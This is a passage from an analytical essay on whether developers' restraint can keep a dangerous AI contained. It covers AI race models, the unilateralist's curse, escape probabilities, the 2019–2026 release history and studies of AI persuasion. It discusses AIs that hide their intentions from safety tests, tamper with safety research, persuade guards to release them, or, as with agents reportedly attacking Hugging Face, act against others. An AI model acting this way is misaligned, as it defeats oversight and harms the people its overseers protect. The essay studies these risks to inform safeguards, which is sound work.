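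However, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. When both µ and e are low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. For two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42 per cent if they know each other's capability and 56 per cent if they know only their own.

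These percentages illustrate what can happen without gullibility. They are not forecasts, since nobody knows the value of µ or e for real developers. Every team in the model understands exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are but takes them anyway. The restraint reply works only if people both recognise the danger and refuse to take the risk.

### How bad would losing be?

The result depends heavily on enmity, e, which is the difference in value between winning and a rival's safe success, divided by the difference between winning and a disaster. Suppose a company considers winning 10 units better than a rival's safe success, and the rival's safe success 90 units better than a disaster. Winning is then 100 units better than a disaster, so e is 10/100, or 0.1. The worse a disaster is compared with losing, the lower e becomes.

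With e = 0.1 and µ = 1, five teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety. If they know everything about capabilities, the risk is about 22 per cent, compared with 83 per cent when e = 1. Competitors who believe an escaped AI would ruin all of them therefore have much less reason to race than competitors who fear each other more. They may still take some risk when the race is close.

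In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams could not drop out of the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) added that option in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. They assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and allowed the catastrophe to be far worse than losing the race. In their model, if the catastrophe is bad enough, each state does best by pausing even if the other races.

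At lower costs, the outcome depends on how the states compare. Two closely matched states may both race because each fears the other will get there first. In another range of costs, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but neither wants to pause alone, so the result depends on trust. The leader may also pause while the weaker state races, because the pause gives the weaker state a chance to catch up. Drexler's hope for a cautious group with a safe lead would fail in that situation, unless the leader could stop the other state.

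*Safety Not Guaranteed* is more reassuring about weak competitors. In this analysis of races between states, a trailing state that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Later work also qualified the finding about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that states compete less when they discover a large gap between them. This can offset the danger when they discover that they are close, so secrecy is not always safer. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory, as in the 2013 model when µ is low.

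Competitors in models calculate correctly, so experiments are useful for showing what people do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Each Unsafe choice increased the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

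The researchers had expected a higher maximum risk to make players more careful, but found no significant difference between the groups with limits of 60 and 90 per cent. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. They were also more likely to choose it when behind than when ahead.

These patterns support the idea that the state of a race can matter more than the size of the danger, but they came from exploratory analyses done after the preregistered predictions failed. In addition, a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an escaped AI could hurt everybody. The players were also individuals, without boards, regulators or customers.

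Those institutions can change which choices are profitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems as reasons competition does not always reduce safety. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind a rival. Governments could therefore either correct the companies' incentives or act on the same ones.

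### One optimist is enough

Even if nobody were competing and every developer wanted only what is best for humanity, the number of developers would still be a problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied cases in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic one decides, so the group takes the action too often. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

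In one of their examples, a wealthy Australian landowner named Thomas Austin imported and released a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could "do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and became the country's most reviled pests. Another example concerns the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which perhaps four governments knew and had kept secret. In the late 1970s, the staff of an American magazine worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was harmful.

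The curse comes from ordinary errors of judgement. Suppose that five laboratories each have a confined AI, and that releasing any of these AIs would do harm. The true value of release is −1, where 0 means that it makes no difference. Each laboratory estimates this value with a random, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. It releases its AI only if its estimate is above 0.

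A laboratory makes that mistake when its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time, so it correctly refuses about 84 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.84⁵, or about 42 per cent, which leaves a 58 per cent chance of at least one release. That chance rises to 82 per cent with ten laboratories and 97 per cent with 20.

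If the five hold a vote and follow the majority, a single optimist can no longer decide for everyone. A release then requires at least three of them to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is only about 3 per cent.

The mistake is also less likely when the harm is greater. If the true value is −2, each laboratory has a 2.3 per cent chance of making the mistake, and the chance that at least one of five does is 11 per cent. If the true value is −3, the chance that at least one does is below 1 per cent. Defenders of restraint can therefore accept the model and still argue that laboratories would easily recognise the danger of a superintelligence that wanted to escape. This argument is weaker if the AI hides its intentions, because a bad release would then look like a good one.

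### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in such a situation should become less willing to act alone. They can do this by sharing their evidence and reasoning, requiring more confidence in their own judgement before acting on it, or deferring to the group.

The second method works even if the laboratories never talk to each other. A laboratory about to release its AI should ask why the others have not. Its decision matters only if all the others refuse, and in that case its estimate of the value of release is probably the highest, and so probably too high. In one version of the model, the best rule for four laboratories is to release only if the estimated value is above 1, rather than above 0. When the true value is −1, this rule reduces the chance of a harmful release from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent.

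The rule also makes a good release less likely. When the true value of release is +1, the chance that at least one of the four goes ahead falls from nearly 100 per cent to 94 per cent. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the curse is not a flaw in all collective action, since rational people can allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues agreed about ideal reasoners but doubted that humans could do the calculation in practice.

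Deferring to the group is simpler. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. Because the scientists had agreed to wait for a joint decision, they did not all have to reach the same view of the danger on their own.

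A pause among AI developers would have to be international, which would make it harder to enforce. If laboratories obey only their national laws, the country with the most favourable view of release is the most likely to allow it, so the unilateralist's curse applies to governments too. A vote also fails if one participant intends to go ahead whatever the result. If only those able to release such an AI can vote, the vote leaves out anyone who thought the project too dangerous to start, so the voters may be more optimistic than experts as a whole.

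Giving every laboratory a veto would be safer than a majority vote. When release has a value of −1, the chance that all five wrongly approve it is about one in 10,000. But when the value is +1, all five would approve it only 42 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic member now decides for the group. If nobody could undo a release, wrongly blocking it may be better than wrongly approving it.

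Critics have defended acting alone, including in an online essay titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. The historical record gives this view some support, and Bostrom and colleagues admitted that much progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped to balance an excessive respect for authority. An earlier version of the paper adds that many past gambles on science may have been a single bet that happened to pay off (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*). If so, a long run of good results is weaker evidence about the next gamble than it seems.

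### How long is "eventually"?

The word "eventually" in the escape claim relies on repeated chances, and every additional laboratory adds to them.

Suppose that a laboratory's AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting out each week, by any route. Over five years, or 260 weeks, the chance that it gets out is 1 − 0.999²⁶⁰, or about 23 per cent. Each of ten independent laboratories could therefore correctly say that its own AI will probably stay contained for five years, even though the chance that at least one of the ten gets out is 1 − 0.999²⁶⁰⁰, or about 93 per cent.

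This assumes that the weekly chance never changes. If it instead halves every year as the guards improve, the weekly chances for one laboratory add up to 0.052 in the first year, 0.026 in the second, 0.013 in the third, and so on. The sum over all years never exceeds 0.104. The total probability of escape can't be greater than that sum, so it is at most about 10 per cent.

| Weekly chance at each laboratory | One laboratory, five years | Ten laboratories, five years | One laboratory, no time limit | Ten laboratories, no time limit |
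|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 23% | 93% | Certain in the end | Certain in the end |
| Starts at 0.1% and halves every year | 10% | 64% | 10% | 65% |
| Starts at 0.1% and doubles every year | 80% | Over 99.9% | Certain in the end | Certain in the end |

Escape may still be certain eventually if the risk falls too slowly. Suppose the weekly chance drops to half its original value in the second year, a third in the third year, a quarter in the fourth, and so on. These chances add up without limit, so escape is certain in the end. But a single laboratory's total would take more than 300,000 years to reach 50 per cent, so that certainty may have no practical importance.

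**Correlated errors.** Laboratories may fail for the same reasons, because they read the same research, hire from the same companies and use similar tests. If all ten would fail in the same weeks, the five-year risk of at least one failure would be 23 per cent, the same as for a single laboratory, rather than the 93 per cent expected if their failures were independent.

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, in which a single overoptimistic laboratory releases a harmful AI, but they also make voting less effective. If half the variance in each laboratory's error comes from a source they all share, the chance that at least one of five releases the harmful AI falls from 58 to about 41 per cent, while the chance that a majority votes for release rises from 3 to about 11 per cent. An AI that could fool everyone's safety tests would cause shared errors, so gullibility matters even in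 a model where a harmful release can happen without it.

Uncertainty about the AI itself also limits how far repetition can raise the chance of an escape. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI cannot get out of any of the boxes, and a 50 per cent chance that it gets out of each with a probability of 0.2 per cent a week. The average is still 0.1 per cent a week. After five years with ten laboratories, the chance of at least one escape is just under 50 per cent, and more time or more laboratories cannot raise it above 50 per cent. This limit holds even if nobody improves the boxes, because there is a 50 per cent chance that they are already good enough.

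**Learning from incidents.** The halving in the table would most likely come from experience with failed attempts and minor breakouts. If pooling that experience let ten laboratories learn ten times as fast, the weekly chance would halve about every five weeks, and their combined risk would never exceed about 10 per cent. In the racing model, sharing information about capabilities increases the danger, but sharing information about failures does not show a company how close its rival is. Competition still discourages companies from sharing their failures, because an account of a failure may reveal secrets or damage the company's reputation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that a race would increase secrecy.

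Guards can learn only from attempts that somebody notices, and a cautious AI might make very few before one succeeds.

Each new AI model may be better at finding ways out. If better security halves the weekly chance of escape every year and greater ability doubles it, the chance stays at 0.1 per cent. If ability instead outpaces security so that the weekly chance doubles every year, one laboratory's cumulative risk rises from 5 per cent after one year to 80 per cent after five. But AI can also improve security by finding flaws in the box before another AI does.

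## What developers did: releases and refusals to release, 2019 to 2026

If the restraint reply is right, developers who see a danger in an AI will hold it back for as long as the danger lasts. They have had many chances to do so since 2019. Their record is an imperfect test of the reply, because no developer has yet announced a superintelligence that wanted to escape, but it shows how companies behave when they fear a product they could sell.

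### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory of about a hundred people, announced a language model called GPT-2. It published a weak version and withheld the full one, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

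By then, withholding GPT-2 offered little protection. A student in Munich had built a copy in June and decided, after talking to OpenAI and others, not to publish it. Two computer scientists from Brown University built another full-sized copy and published it in August, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. The danger also turned out to be small. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight, though he thinks the concern was reasonable at the time.

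Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, held back its first model for longer, about a year. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, with a warning that it might give false answers or harmful instructions. Anthropic began to sell access to Claude the following March because a competitor had released a chatbot, not because Claude had become safer. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

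Google had a chatbot by 2021 but kept it from the public. In December 2022 its executives told staff that mistakes would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Sotala had described this pattern, in which a start-up overtakes a cautious large company.

### Internet access as a product feature

Developers connected their models to the internet to make them more useful, without any AI having asked them to. The philosophers who wrote about keeping an AI in a box had expected that it would have to talk its keepers into giving it a connection.

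In December 2021 OpenAI researchers described WebGPT, a model that searched the web to make its answers more accurate. They discussed the risk that a model might change the outside world to its advantage, for example by editing Wikipedia to create a source for its answer. They judged this risk very low because WebGPT could only search and follow links and seemed far too weak to gain further access.

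Microsoft connected a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 to its search engine in February 2023. A month later OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run programs and use other companies' travel and shopping services. By the end of March a programmer had published Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could pursue a goal by itself. In April somebody gave it the goal of destroying humanity, but it made no progress.

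The mass-market product came only 15 months after the researchers' warning. That is strong evidence about developers' incentives but weaker evidence about their restraint, because hardly anyone believed that these models could escape. The first truly dangerous model will probably be built by a company whose customers already pay for internet access and tools, so refusing to connect it would now mean taking away a standard feature.

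### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is the one kind of release that a developer cannot undo. In February 2023, Meta tried to prevent misuse of its model LLaMA by sending the weights only to researchers who applied for them. But anyone with a copy could release the model, and about a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove their copies, but others kept spreading.

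In July 2023 Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. Other companies, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, did the same with their models. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2.

Developers still disagree about releasing open weights. In the summer of 2026, supporters published a letter defending the practice, but Anthropic did not sign it. As the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later, warning that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Amodei added that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights.

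A developer can also publish a model's weights but try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro this way on 23 October 2026, after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse.

Moonshot published the weights 12 days after the release. Removing the material was a form of restraint, but Moonshot can't stop anyone who has the weights from training the model on that material.

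### Anthropic withholds Mythos

The best-known refusal came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gave the model's hacking ability as the main reason. Without human help, Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their developers had missed. This ability could help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it.

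No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. It stated in a footnote that the decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Defenders of restraint can cite this as a case where a company saw a danger and acted without being forced to. Anthropic could also reverse the decision at any time.

About 50 organisations that maintain important software got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, but only for cybersecurity. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months,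 possibly without safeguards.

So Anthropic meant the refusal to be temporary. It planned to give defenders a head start, and it said in a passage Willison quoted that its eventual goal was for customers to use such models widely. Willison accepted the delay as a reasonable trade-off. A head start makes sense against human hackers, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whoever gets the next model. It would also let defenders fix some of the flaws an escaping AI might use, but it would not change what the AI wanted.

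Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, a week after the June expansion, along with Mythos 5 for the organisations that already had access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5's safeguards pass risky questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

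The public had waited nine weeks. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release, and seven days later it released Fable to the public. This was probably not as bad as it looks, because testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the work must have been well advanced when Anthropic made that statement. Passing questions to a weaker model also avoids much of the difficulty of telling good uses from bad ones, though it means refusing some legitimate work. Still, Anthropic itself judged the safeguards good enough, and it stood to earn money from the launch.

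### The government as gatekeeper

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for all customers.

Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the only method it had seen exposed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that perfect protection against such methods was probably impossible for anyone, and that requiring it across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but only under a clear and fair legal process.

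Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, then relaxed the controls altogether on 30 June. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. Bove points out that Anthropic had good reason to end the standoff, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would dislike the government being able to turn off its models at will.

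The episode supports the restraint reply in part, because it showed that people could still withdraw a model after its release, even when it had a very large number of users. They could do so because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Kimi K3.1 Pro could not have been withdrawn this way. But the suspension lasted only 18 days, and the developer that had been the most cautious in April spent that time trying to end it.

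### In use inside the company

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic said in its risk report on the model that staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and other work in which it acted as an agent.

Withholding a model from the public protects people from others who might misuse it, but does little to confine the model, because its developer can still use it internally. An engineer may let an agent edit the company's code, run its experiments and prepare data for training the next model, whereas a member of the public who asks a chatbot for a recipe gives it no access to the developer's computers. An AI that wanted to escape would therefore have better opportunities inside the company. It could also stay there and influence its successors.

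In its report, Anthropic treats as real the risk that an AI could use its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The company did not believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous goals, but it was worried enough about accidents to hold a 24-hour review, the first of its kind at the company, before giving the model to staff widely. In the system card, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, meaning the one that behaved most as its makers intended. It also described rare cases of reckless behaviour by early versions and admitted that using the model internally had exposed problems in its safety processes.

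Staff got the model after a one-day review, while the public got a version with extra safeguards nine weeks after the announcement. This order makes sense if the danger is misuse by criminals, because employees are fewer and easier to trust. But the wait before internal use matters more if the danger is the AI itself, since delaying a launch doesn't stop the company from using the model.

By November Anthropic had gone further with another model. Amodei said in an essay, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), that the company had limited its staff's use of a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This step is among the closest in this history to what the restraint reply recommends, since it kept a working AI away from people and systems that could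 have used it.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

OpenAI, by contrast, paused some of its work because of its AI's own behaviour. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a more limited pause, covering only parts of the company's frontier development, and OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. That month its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

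On 28 July, employees of rival companies, including Pachocki, published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" that could control the pace of automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). By the next day, more than 1,200 people from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

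The signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not promise to slow down or ask anyone else to do so yet. They also said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

Signing a statement is much easier than delaying a product, so the statement is better evidence of what these people believe than of what they will do. Even signing may have felt risky to some. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list from the first day, in which 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous.

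More than a thousand people in the industry signed the statement, which said that good sense inside one company was not enough. Many of them were presumably the kind of sensible engineers Pinker and LeCun expected to hold back a dangerous machine.

### A six-week delay

Amodei took up the phrase in September. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that this had changed. AI was now speeding up the development of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of agents might do. He thought one or two extra years spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

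His plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work in-house with almost the same access as employees, democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and those countries would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment. In the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

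Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones.

Shares in Anthropic, which had gone public only that month, rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors will not tolerate any delay. Nolan also reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

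How much the world gains from the delay is another matter. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put the steps through its own mathematical model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives these median estimates:

| Step | What it postpones | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
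| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all office work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A six-week training delay shrinks to a few days because Anthropic's scientists can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the run starts late but with better methods. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and slows the cycle in which each model helps build the next. All the figures are uncertain, and those for waiting periods assume that developers observe them throughout a period of very fast progress. Lifland thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly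 too low.

The comparison also depends on what the delay is for. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the added security could outweigh two or three days of postponed progress.

### Why refusals end

Most of these refusals were meant to prevent misuse. OpenAI worried about spammers, Meta about people who might abuse LLaMA, and Anthropic about hackers. The AI's own conduct was a reason for OpenAI's pause in July and Anthropic's one-day review. It was also part of the reason for Anthropic's later limits on training and internal use.

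This difference in motive helps to explain why the refusals were short. A company that fears misuse can reasonably stop refusing once equally capable models are public, since a criminal could use one of those instead. This was close to Anthropic's reason for selling Claude in 2023. The reasoning fails for an AI that wants to escape, because a rival's release of such an AI would not make a second one safer to release. A developer who understood this might refuse for longer than the past cases suggest.

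However, a developer would need to know that its AI wanted to escape before it could refuse release for that reason. Testers can easily demonstrate misuse by asking a model to break into a computer and seeing whether it does. An AI that hides its intentions would not show them in a test like this, and the developer would still have all the usual reasons to release it.

The lengths of these refusals are weak evidence that restraint is shrinking. Before the rush that followed ChatGPT, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months and Anthropic withheld the first Claude for a year. Anthropic later held back a public version of Mythos for nine weeks. GPT-2 and the first Claude turned out to be fairly harmless, so ending those refusals was not a failure. Lasting refusals are also harder to count, because a company that quietly abandons a dangerous project doesn't announce it.

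### Whether one company can stop alone

Developers say that a pause by one company would mostly change who is in front. If the leading company is three months ahead and stops for a year, and nobody else reacts, a rival will catch up after three months and lead for the other nine. The pause will have delayed progress by three months. In general, a pause of any length causes a delay no longer than the company's lead.

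Amodei estimates that American companies are a few months apart and six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, one company could gain a few months at most by stopping, and all of them together could gain up to a year. Anything longer would require China to stop as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that it can be built safely.

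The assumption that nobody reacts could be wrong in either direction. A company that stops may lose customers and researchers to its rivals and so speed them up. But rivals also copy the leader and spend money partly because it is ahead, so they might slow down if it stopped. Amodei relies on this tendency to copy. In what he calls a race to the top, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, attracts recruits who care about it, and asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

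Critics argue that if good examples spread so easily, a long pause might spread too. Nobody forces Anthropic to train its next model. Amodei acknowledges this when he writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The 2026 delays also show that a leading company can choose to hold back for some weeks and survive. The claim "we cannot stop alone" therefore rests on a judgement that a longer stop would do little good, or that too much would be lost.

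Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the "race to the top" on safety, and so draws others into both races. He considers the safety standards at that "top" badly inadequate. The argument about less careful rivals is also weak because every company can use it. If each one goes ahead because it trusts itself more than the others, at most one can be right that it is the most careful.

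Lifland accepts that the American lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion from it. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than any lead provides, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as he could without losing.

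Amodei would instead give the American government the power to block training or release when safety work has fallen behind. Companies would then no longer have to fear stopping alone. But restraint would depend on legislators, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, because they move so slowly.

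## How persuadable people are: experiments and cases, 2022 to 2026

Human gullibility matters to both sides of the dispute, but for twenty years the main direct evidence was a small number of role-played AI-box games. Researchers have since had language models talk with tens of thousands of people and measured the effects on them.

### What one conversation does to an opinion

In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI that is trying to persuade them, and then rate their agreement again. A control group has a neutral conversation or none, and the effect is the difference between the groups, in points.

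In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was more likely than a human opponent to increase people's agreement with its position in online debates, and that it was more persuasive when it had personal information about them.

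Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average, so the advantage it gave in the earlier debates may not be general.

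*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* directly compares AI with skilled human persuaders, which the figures above do not. In the study, 6,923 people talked with either an AI or a human persuader without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

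| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 points |
| AI without limits | About 13 points |

None of the 275 humans in the first two studies did better than the AI average. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

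The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the same pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive the conversation was, and the number of accurate claims predicted this less well. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

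An AI's keepers could use this finding by installing software that passes on only 50 of its words every minute and a half. This would remove the advantage the AI gets from volume, but would also make it somewhat less useful. The AI would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and some guards might give in to one.

Other comparisons have been less favourable to AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combines earlier studies, some of which found AI at least as persuasive as human communicators and others less persuasive. Differences in context explained much of the variation. The 2026 comparison covers only typed conversations between strangers, so a trusted colleague, or someone speaking face to face, might do better against an AI than the debaters did.

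When the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading offers little protection if a guard can release an AI during the conversation. A required waiting period would give the effect time to weaken, though the results after one month suggest that much of it would remain after a few days.

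### From opinions to actions

A guard could come to think more kindly of an AI without letting it out. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would act, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition, with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

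The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, close to zero. Providing facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the signatures it produced came mainly from existing supporters.

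So the many studies of opinion are weaker evidence about guards than their size suggests. They also draw attention to hostile guards, whom an AI may have little hope of converting. The more important case is a guard who already half believes that the AI deserves more freedom and may only need encouragement to act.

AI can also outdo professionals at getting people to act, at least when the stakes are small. In the last of the 2026 comparisons with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

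Google DeepMind's own tests were more mixed. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked with the company's model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and others read a set of one-sided information cards. The results depended on the subject:

- **Public policy:** The model changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but it did not significantly increase donations.
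- **Finance:** It persuaded more people to stake bonus money on their chosen investments, but not to ask for a meeting with an adviser.
- **Health:** It had no significant effect on either of the actions the researchers measured. Without instructions to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

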